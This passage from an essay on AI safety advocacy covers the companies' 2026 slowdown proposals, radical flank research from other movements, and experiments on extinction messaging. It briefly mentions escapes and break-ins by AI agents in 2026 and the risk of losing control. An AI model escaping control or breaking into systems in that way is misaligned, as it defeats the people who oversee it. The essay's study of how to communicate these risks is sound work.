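| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. Even so, the delay is less than half of the shorter period that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. The comparison isn't quite fair to him, because he would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially and has other measures in mind, but this is the only rule with a specific number.

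MIRI objects to more than the number of days. Amodei wrote in November that some people imagine building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, but that careful developers can make the risk very small. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the chance isn't fixed, but they deny that care can reduce it enough with present methods. If they are right, a slower race using those methods would still end in disaster.

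### Whether to leave

Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). On 8 October he addressed the companies' researchers in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admitted that he had once played down similar warnings from colleagues because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

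The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed with this kind of advice. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes two plans. In the first, campaigners win a global pause that lasts for decades. In the second, they fail, and the companies that care most about alignment stop together for as long as their lead allows, using their most advanced models to work on alignment. Alexander thought the first plan offered the best chance of survival. But the second needs good alignment teams at the leading companies, and he thought people who urged safety staff to quit, or a single company to stop regardless of its rivals, were giving up the second plan's chance of working for little or no gain.

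Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a one-company pause. In a better version, a company stops capabilities work, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Irving did not think it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others did, because they would have to judge ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

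Benton's new job suggests a middle position between Bengio's and Alexander's. If embedded evaluators really get the same access as employees, a researcher can leave a company and still see what it is doing. That wouldn't replace the alignment teams, but leaving would do less harm to safety.

### Why the companies moved

One explanation is that the maximalists acted as a radical flank, whose more extreme demands made it acceptable to propose a slowdown. They had spent three years telling the public that AI could kill everyone, and by September people were frightened and legislators wanted to act. Senator Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Berkowitz called this the "more extreme alternative" and suggested that the companies were backing a slowdown to avoid a crackdown whose terms they had not chosen.

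Amodei gave the other explanation, that AI progress had sped up and the security incidents had shown what might go wrong. This accounts better for the timing. Company leaders had been hearing warnings about extinction since 2023 without changing course, so the warnings alone can't explain why they changed course in September 2026. Their employees had also published their statement six weeks before Coxon resigned. The statement is about the automation of AI research and doesn't mention the incidents, which suggests that rapid progress alone had already worried many employees.

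Amodei's account of his own motives is not decisive, though. A chief executive who was responding to political pressure would probably still prefer to cite technical reasons. Other evidence could separate the two explanations:

- **Early drafts.** If Anthropic was planning the September essay before Coxon's posts and discussing METR's findings, that would favour the incidents. Drafts that dwell on Sanders or the polls would favour public pressure.
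- **The signatories' earlier views.** Researchers could ask the people who signed in July what they would have signed in 2024. Those who had wanted a slowdown for years but kept quiet would support the first explanation, and those who had changed their minds would support the second.
- **Other countries.** Berkowitz reported that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. This fits the first explanation, since China has no comparable protest movement, but Chinese companies are also behind and have a different government to answer to.
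- **Behaviour after the election.** If the companies had only wanted to get through the November midterms, they should have lost interest afterwards. Amodei made more detailed proposals four weeks later, which counts somewhat against Sacks's suspicion.

When John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement, he wrote that it would help to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. This suggests that people in his position needed to know that their colleagues agreed before they could act together. But that reassurance came from other insiders, who could have provided it without MIRI's help.

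Progress and the incidents seem to have been the main cause, and public alarm probably made the companies move faster. The maximalists deserve some credit for that alarm, but it is hard to say how much. Sanders cited "the very people building this technology", and the 2023 proposal Amodei mentioned was the six-month pause letter, which Yudkowsky had refused to sign.

### How far the middle moved

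| Proposal | What would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinitely |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet, but governments would develop the means to slow down | Not stated |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing, but models would improve more slowly | Up to the American lead, unless China joins |
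| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of each new leading model in AI research | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Lifland, December 2026 | AI research and development | Until a deal with China takes over or talks fail |

In 2023 few people at the leading companies would sign a letter asking for a six-month pause. By late 2026 their chief executives accepted that AI was advancing too fast, that outsiders should inspect their work and that governments should negotiate with China about AI. Amodei even wanted the government to be able to block training it considered too dangerous. Critics' demands had grown even more. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and Alexander complained that many people in AI safety now treated anything less than a global pause as discredited.

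But the companies had not adopted even the moderate six-month pause demanded in 2023. In November 2026, Amodei still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop AI first and that its benefits are great, and said he believes developers can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported much of the legislation Amodei proposed but thought that even Anthropic's best practice was "woefully inadequate".

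Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The maximalists think it should have reached that conclusion already. Greer and Karpf object that Anthropic should not be the one to decide.

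## Whether a radical wing helps moderates in other movements

The events of 2026 are a single case, which can't show whether the maximalists made it easier for company leaders to propose a slowdown. Other movements have had radical wings for much longer, and social scientists have tried to measure how those wings affect moderates. They describe two opposing mechanisms, contrast and contamination. Contrast occurs when people compare the moderates with the radicals and find the moderates more reasonable than they otherwise would. Contamination occurs when people's dislike of the radicals spreads to everyone who seems to be on the same side. The net effect on moderates, called the radical flank effect, is positive when contrast is stronger and negative when contamination is stronger.

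### Money and laws in the civil rights era

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in his research on the American civil rights movement. He tested the widespread belief that Black militants had hurt the whole movement by provoking a white backlash. To see whether outside supporters had stopped giving, he gathered figures on the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970, from the cautious National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Support grew roughly five- to sevenfold during the peak of radical action in the early 1960s, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022). Moderate groups such as the NAACP received more of the new money than SNCC did.

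Haines's data are poor. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, noted that Haines had estimated or lacked 46% of the income figures. Haines also left out the income of the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, although he thought their growing appeal had made white Americans readier to accept the moderates. Donations might also have grown because civil rights had become a much bigger national issue, partly through the moderates' own work.

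Haines also cited legislation as evidence. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and these laws met long-standing demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. An official who fears more unrest may make a deal with the moderates to end it, even if his opinion of them hasn't changed, so this effect differs somewhat from contrast. Radicals can help moderates in this way only if they can cause trouble.

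### Tactics or agenda?

Historical records also leave cause and effect unclear, because a group may turn radical after a moderate rival has started winning. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem by using invented groups in two experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate with 1,656.

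Within each experiment, everyone read the same description of a moderate group after reading about another group, whose aims and behaviour the researchers varied at random. The other animal rights group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The other climate group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

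The table gives average support for the moderate group, depending on what people had read about the other one.

| The other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

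Averaged over both agendas, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate one. Each gain is about a seventh of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 54% of the time. The radicals lost far more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99.

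A radical agenda had no reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, though it made the group that held it much less popular. Simpson and colleagues concluded that a radical group's effect on support for moderates comes from its tactics. They suspected that outsiders trust what a group does more than what it says it wants.

The evidence that agendas don't matter is weaker than the evidence that tactics do. In the climate experiment, people rated the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the moderate ones, but the radical agenda only 26 points more radical than the moderate one, so the test of agendas used a smaller contrast. The condition most relevant to AI is a radical agenda with moderate tactics, which describes MIRI. Compared with the condition where the other group was moderate in both respects, support for the moderates was 0.22 points higher in one experiment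 and 1.75 points higher in the climate experiment. With only a few hundred people in each condition, chance could easily produce differences this small, but the researchers could also have missed a modest benefit.

The design also made it easier to see a contrast between the two groups, as the researchers acknowledged, because participants read about them in quick succession. Participants had to answer questions to show that they had understood each description, and no opponent told them that the groups were really the same.

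In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues got less consistent results using fake newspaper articles. In a British experiment with 485 people, about a campaign over sustainable food at a university, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In an American experiment with 455 people, about fracking, it lowered support for the radicals instead. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

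### Real road blockades

Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, blockaded the M25 motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022. *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023) describes a YouGov survey used to test whether the protest would increase support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group. YouGov questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people just before the blockade and 1,415 of them again afterwards.

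Sam Nadel, summarising the resulting 2024 paper in Big Issue, wrote that awareness of the protest made people more likely to support Friends of the Earth. But the gain seems to have been slight. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, say that surveys around real events have supported the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent". The survey also had no comparison group unexposed to the news, and the UN climate summit in Egypt had opened the day before the blockade, so the summit may have affected the responses too. Still, the survey is a useful check on the experiments because it involved a real protest and a real moderate group.

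Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest, gives a similar account of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. Cathy Rogers of the lab told Transformer that the public disliked the tactics but that the protests massively raised the profile of insulation. Insulate Britain said its direct action had failed, but more moderate groups then gained traction and won policy changes. This is plausible, but soaring energy prices were also making insulation attractive at about the same time. The lab also ran a survey for Just Stop Oil in April 2022, so it isn't wholly detached.

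### When radicals do harm

Other researchers have found that extreme protest puts people off. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments on causes including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme protests made people identify less with the causes, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Nylund and colleagues tested descriptions of climate protests on 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme tactics alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

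A larger trial suggests how both results could be right. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from the trial, in which 2,573 people in Britain each read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive protests and 649 others read none. Readers were 3% more likely to support environmental policies but 5% less likely to call themselves environmentalists. People can move towards a movement's policies while avoiding its label. Someone might likewise support mandatory testing of AI models but not want to be seen as a "doomer".

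The clearest evidence of a radical wing harming a moderate group comes from Germany. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They compared attitudes to Fridays for Future, which held authorised marches, after coverage of its own protests and after coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones.

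Even the benefit on the left didn't last. Over the longer run, the odds of a favourable comment at left-leaning outlets rose by 14% for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future but by only 7% for every 100 about Last Generation. People who comment on news sites aren't typical citizens, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a gain in a one-off experiment would persist over several years of campaigning. It also fits poorly with Simpson and colleagues' finding that party loyalty made no difference to the effect in the United States.

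Violence by radicals seems to make moderates more likely to share in the backlash. Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the research in 2025 and found many positive effects, but thought a negative one more likely when radicals used violence, according to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*. In Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, radicals who threw stones still helped the moderates. But reading about stones thrown by a made-up group is very different from watching news of an attack on someone's home.

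### What carries over to AI

The AI maximalists are radical mainly in the odds of disaster they give and the policy they want, so the most reliable experimental result, that radical tactics help moderates, applies better to Stop AI than to MIRI or PauseAI. *Radical Flank Effects* applies slightly better to the maximalists, because Haines thinks outsiders judge how radical a group is by its rhetoric as well as its aims and tactics, and the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is radical rhetoric. None of these experiments varied how likely a group said disaster was, so they can't show whether a 99% estimate makes a 10% estimate sound sensible or makes both sound hysterical.

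People who took Yudkowsky's 2023 airstrike passage as a call for violence may react to it as they would to violent tactics, which carry the greatest risk of discrediting moderates by association.

Contrast also requires an audience that knows about both groups, so voters who have never heard of Redwood Research or MIRI can't find Redwood reasonable by comparison. Just Stop Oil received years of heavy press coverage, and 83% of the 250 people Berglund and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had heard of it, but only 17 of the 250 (7%) could describe its demand reasonably well. AI safety groups are much less famous, and the difference between a pause, a halt and a licensing scheme is harder to follow than the difference between new oil licences and old ones.

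Mayrhofer and colleagues noticed that negative results come mostly from experiments with invented groups, while studies of real groups tend to find neutral or positive effects. They suggested that annoyance may be strongest when people first meet a group and then fade. If so, the public may for now react to AI protesters much as participants reacted to the invented groups, since most people are meeting these protesters for the first time.

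Legislators, their staff and donors are a different audience because they can learn which groups want what, and are few enough for a moderate to explain the difference in person. Haines's evidence is also about donors, but the outsiders who gave to the NAACP were choosing it over more radical groups. In AI safety, some funders may support both moderates and radicals, so a grant to a moderate group doesn't necessarily mean the donor has rejected the radicals.

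Officials and companies may also respond to pressure without admiring the moderates any more than before, as Haines thought Congress did in the 1960s. The pressure from AI maximalists comes from bills rather than comparable unrest. If companies backed a slowdown partly to avoid something like Senator Sanders's ban, as Berkowitz suggested, the maximalists helped by making the alternative to a slowdown worse for those companies. Moderates could benefit from this without criticising anyone, as long as they had a proposal ready that the companies preferred.

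### When distancing would produce the benefit

The moderate groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiments gained support without mentioning the radicals, but the researchers had already spelled out the difference between the groups. Outside an experiment, someone has to explain that difference, and the researchers thought that moderates who openly dissociated themselves from the radicals might strengthen the contrast. They also warned that opponents could weaken or even reverse it by persuading the public that the two groups were closely aligned. Leicht similarly doubts whether AI moderates can look separate from the radicals.

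*Are You One of Those Women?* (McCammon, Bergner and Arch, 2015) examines the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment in Texas from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. One women's group distanced itself from another to win support from the political elite. The paper concludes that the conflict fuelled a positive radical flank effect and helped the activists reach important goals. The study covers only one campaign in one state, but the case is closer to the position of AI moderates than any of the climate studies, because the distancing was public and aimed at politicians.

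Taken together, the studies suggest that distancing would create a benefit for moderates under these conditions:

- The audience has heard of the radicals and might otherwise assume that the moderates agree with them.
- The audience still sees both groups as working on the same problem, because otherwise it has no reason to compare them.
- The audience can easily grasp the difference, and opponents can't easily deny it.
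- The moderates offer something that the audience can support instead.

Condemning violence is easy to understand, but it doesn't separate moderates from MIRI, because Yudkowsky and Soares also condemned the attack on Altman's home. Disagreeing about the odds does separate them, but that difference may mean little to a busy senator. Policy is probably the most useful difference to point out. For example, a moderate can tell the senator that a bill requires outside testing and doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Bringing up airstrikes with a senator who has never heard of Yudkowsky may create the association the moderate wanted to avoid.

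The Labour Party's experience shows how hard it is for moderates to stop opponents from linking them to radicals. Its leader, Keir Starmer, and Rachel Reeves, then its shadow chancellor, called Just Stop Oil "pathetic". But Labour also opposed new oil and gas licences, and the businessman Dale Vince had given money to both Labour and Just Stop Oil. In 2023 the Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". That summer public opinion swung against a ban on new licences, mostly among people who had voted Conservative. Berglund and colleagues attribute the swing to the government's arguments, including those about energy independence from Russia, rather than to the protests. By February 2025 Labour had won an election, and supporters of the ban again outnumbered opponents.

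## Experiments on how people respond to extinction messages

Studies of climate and animal rights groups offer only indirect hints about how people respond to warnings that AI will kill everyone, but researchers have also tested messages about AI directly. Some studies measured whether a message changed people's beliefs, and others measured whether it made them willing to act. A message can change beliefs without making people willing to act. Whether it persuades officials is a separate question, on which there is very little evidence.

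### Changing people's minds

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments, run in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

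The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for testing multiple hypotheses. The researchers suspected that their original question mixed up how likely a disaster was with how bad it would be. People in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

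Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for critics' frequent claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found a small rise, which could easily be chance. People therefore seem able to worry about both, but governments and funders may find it harder because they have limited money and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, draws this distinction between individuals and institutions and leaves open whether extinction talk distracts institutions.

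In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) tested a much stronger version of the maximalist case than a few headlines. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience could do the same. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

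| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, and nobody with a little familiarity lowered theirs. But people who attend a talk with that title are not typical. Their median estimate was around 50% before Soares spoke, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from his arguments and how much from a wish to give the answer that seemed expected. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and some may have left unimpressed. Soares also co-wrote the paper, though it acknowledges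 most of these problems. The results do show that a blunt message need not repel willing listeners, since only 6 of the 89 lowered their estimates.

Written arguments may have less effect. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, reports that arguments for AI risk raised estimates of that risk by an average of 1.3% in a survey of about 570 people. When respondents also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. Kestin's audience heard counterarguments too, but Soares was there to answer them.

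How a writer describes the danger also matters. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment that Tabi Ward led with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Half the stories followed a single victim and the others gave statistics. Every story raised concern, but those with a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one that described an invented future event. Campaigners can therefore make a danger vivid before it happens, although this is harder for extinction because everyone would be a victim.

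### From concern to action

People can believe that AI might kill everyone without changing how they live. A 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, cited in *Effective AI Outreach*, found that 22% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would get people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed closely by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction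 did modestly well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages well because it forces people to choose between them, but it cannot show whether any of them works. A message that ranks last might still move many people if the others are strong. With three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also lower a theme's average, as Trippenbach and colleagues found when a line about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health. They say in their abstract that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in their results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

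People are also poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial of climate messages on 350,000 people. People said beforehand that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages that told people what to do worked better in the trial. Trippenbach and colleagues have evidence only of what people say would motivate them, so their respondents may have marked down a frightening message that would have got them to act.

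They offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages should fail:

- **Avoiding death.** Reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and cling to what they already believe. The paper suggests that a line as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may set this off.
- **Misjudging exponential growth.** People underestimate how fast a process that feeds on itself can run, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
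- **Lack of personal reference points.** People engage with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI messages. The first mechanism fits their own examples badly, because both involve death. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, and they attribute a surge of interest in AI regulation in August 2025 to news about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The third mechanism fits better. They argue that viewers in 1983 could picture nuclear war because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima or remembered bombed cities. If that is right, the escapes and break-ins by AI agents in 2026 should have made a loss of control easier to picture than it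 was when the researchers ran their test.

Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial had a stronger design. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the lab preregistered the trial, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, and then measured their willingness to act. On its index of mobilisation, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

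The 14 is an index score, not a percentage of people. The account does not explain how the lab built the index, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the other harms were scored relative to the most effective one. On that scale, 14 would mean that extinction had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harms. If reading about the environment made an extra 70 people in 1,000 willing to act, reading about extinction would add 10. The index would be the same if those numbers were 7 and 1, but then the choice of message would hardly matter.

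The petition results also aren't broken down by group. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so many people will take at least a small step, but that figure combines people who read about different harms. A breakdown would show whether messages about extinction discourage people from acting or only do badly on questions about willingness to act. The lab planned for eight groups in its proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. If the lab kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, enough to detect a large difference in signing but probably not a small one. The lab also warned in the proposal that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone outside it.

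Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. Participants were also more willing to act on harms that had already begun and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. Anger needs a target, which can change with the week's news. While people were protesting about sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, many participants' comments expressed anger about child safety. The harms might have ranked differently if the trial had run in another month.

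*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points to the same pattern outside the laboratory. PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The numbers are not really comparable, because signing is much easier than marching. The residents also had a local decision to influence and a good chance of winning, which people worried about superintelligence seldom have.

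The two tests had different results for jobs, which came first in America but well behind the environment in Britain. This is partly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental theme. Extinction came last in both tests, even though they used different methods in different countries, which is fairly good evidence that it is a poor opening for a mass campaign. PauseAI's campaign about unemployment, which it uses to bring people round to concern about extinction, therefore looks sensible.

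These results favour people who talk about jobs, children or electricity bills over those who warn of extinction, whether moderate or maximalist. An advocate who warns of a 10% chance that everyone will die is also using an extinction message, as was the Center for AI Safety in its 2023 statement. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over issues like jobs and electricity bills will produce testing, audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe. They concede that it might produce only parental controls and warning labels.

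### Did fear of losing control halve?

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite the warnings. It attributes the figures to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and employs both Trippenbach and Scala. If the figures are right, they would be the most damaging evidence against the maximalists' approach.

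Seismic's publications do not support the claim. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. One survey cannot show a change over two years, so the earlier figure must come from another survey, perhaps with different wording. Seismic Foundation's announcement of the results, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), lists no such fall among its main findings. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same research when they say that concern about losing control was "holding steady" at around 60%, though they also mention polls that suggest a decline in concern about AI harms more generally.

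Small choices about which answers to count can produce a gap as large as the one between 67% and 36%. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), 31% of Americans were extremely concerned about losing human oversight, 27% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. A writer could truthfully report the level of concern as 31%, 58% or 85%. Anyone who compared the 31% with another pollster's equivalent of the 85% would wrongly conclude that concern had collapsed.

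Later polls show unease growing. In 2026, Gallup found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. In Verasight's July poll, *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), 61% said the rise of AI made them anxious. Neither poll covered losing control, so they cannot replace the missing trend. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford cited polling in 2026 in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of the destruction of humanity, which is hard to reconcile with a public that had stopped worrying.

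This growth does not vindicate the maximalists either. People had several other reasons to become more worried, including what AI systems did in 2026.

### Support for a ban

The public also seems to support prohibiting superintelligence, at least when asked about it in a poll. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely American voters and found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until developers met certain conditions. It published the results with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

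The institute campaigns for this policy, and it asked respondents to choose between pairs of opposing statements, so the result depends partly on how it worded the alternative. The prohibition in the question was also conditional. Someone who agrees that companies should prove superintelligence safe before they build it has not agreed to an open-ended halt, let alone to bombing the data centres of countries that refuse to join. Pollsters could learn a lot by stating those possible consequences in their questions.

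Trippenbach and colleagues report that people rank AI low when they compare it with war, climate change or unemployment. A politician who ignores the 69% majority may therefore lose very few votes.

### Officials

Officials differ from the public in their knowledge and powers. In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most expected AI roughly as capable as people within a few years. IST also asked how likely an AI catastrophe would have to be before they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, also from IST, reports that 61% thought the probability had already reached or passed their limit. They answered before that year's security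 incidents became known.

The 111 people who agreed to answer a survey about AI may be more worried than their colleagues. But if the finding is roughly right, many officials already think the danger is serious. They need a policy they can defend and reason to think others will back it. PauseAI's leaders say much the same of the European Parliament.

The survey did not test any message. ControlAI's success in recruiting British politicians shows that cold outreach about superintelligence can work, but no comparison group of politicians received a milder letter. So nobody knows whether ControlAI's bluntness helped, or whether persistence and a well-prepared briefing would have been enough.

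### The experiment that is missing

Moderates and maximalists mostly disagree about how certain to sound and how much to ask for. No published experiment appears to have varied either while keeping the rest of an AI message the same. Hoes and Gilardi, Social Change Lab, and Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with other subjects, and Kestin and Soares tested a single speaker.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer to testing the effect of the speaker. It randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not discuss extinction. Because the texts differed in argument as well as author, the design could not separate the effects of the two.

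How people respond to an extinction warning probably depends heavily on who gives it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of extinction above 10% in September 2026, many people took it for a blunder or for marketing ahead of the company's IPO. Influential figures such as Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, had been giving similar warnings for years, so the suspicion of marketing probably had more to do with Hubinger's employer than with his estimate.

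A better experiment would give everyone an article of the same length with the same arguments, and vary three things at random:

- **Certainty.** Superintelligence "will almost certainly kill everyone", "has a one in ten chance of killing everyone" or "might kill everyone".
- **Demand.** The writer asks for a worldwide halt or for compulsory outside testing.
- **Speaker.** The writer works for MIRI, has just resigned from an AI company or is a professor with no stake in either.

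A control group would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then see the same appeal from a moderate group for a law on testing, but for half of them it would add that the group disagrees with people who say doom is certain. The researchers would ask each person to estimate the risk and say how much they support testing, a pause and a halt, then offer them a real petition and a chance to write to their representative. They would ask again a month later to check whether any effect lasts long enough to be useful to a campaign.

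If the most certain article raised support for the testing law, the maximalists would be helping the moderates. If it lowered support only where the moderate group had not stated its disagreement, that would be the best evidence yet that distancing works. If the "might" article did as well as the other two on every measure, moderates would lose nothing by giving their honest odds, and MIRI could defend its tone only as honest.

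Such a study is affordable. If 25% of people signed the petition after one version and 28% after another, researchers would need about 3,400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing three levels of certainty would therefore take a little over 10,000 people, about as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Researchers would need more people to test whether the effect of certainty depends on the speaker.

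Testing officials is harder because there are few of them. ControlAI or a moderate group could send half of the 650 members of the House of Commons a letter that calls extinction nearly certain and the other half one that calls it a serious possibility, then count the replies and meetings. If 10% answered one letter, about 17.5% would have to answer the other for the difference to be reasonably easy to detect. Including legislators' staff and members of other parliaments would make smaller differences detectable. A campaign that already writes to hundreds of politicians could run this test at almost no extra cost.

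## What happened to moderate policy goals

Nobody has run that experiment on officials, but governments have made much AI policy since the TIME article, and some of it is what moderates wanted. Officials have rarely left evidence of whether maximalists helped or hurt, such as a veto message that complains about doomsayers or an aide's memory of a meeting. Most claims about the maximalists' effect rely on the order of events, which proves little in a period when AI models, company lobbying and public opinion were all changing quickly.

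### Washington and London in 2023

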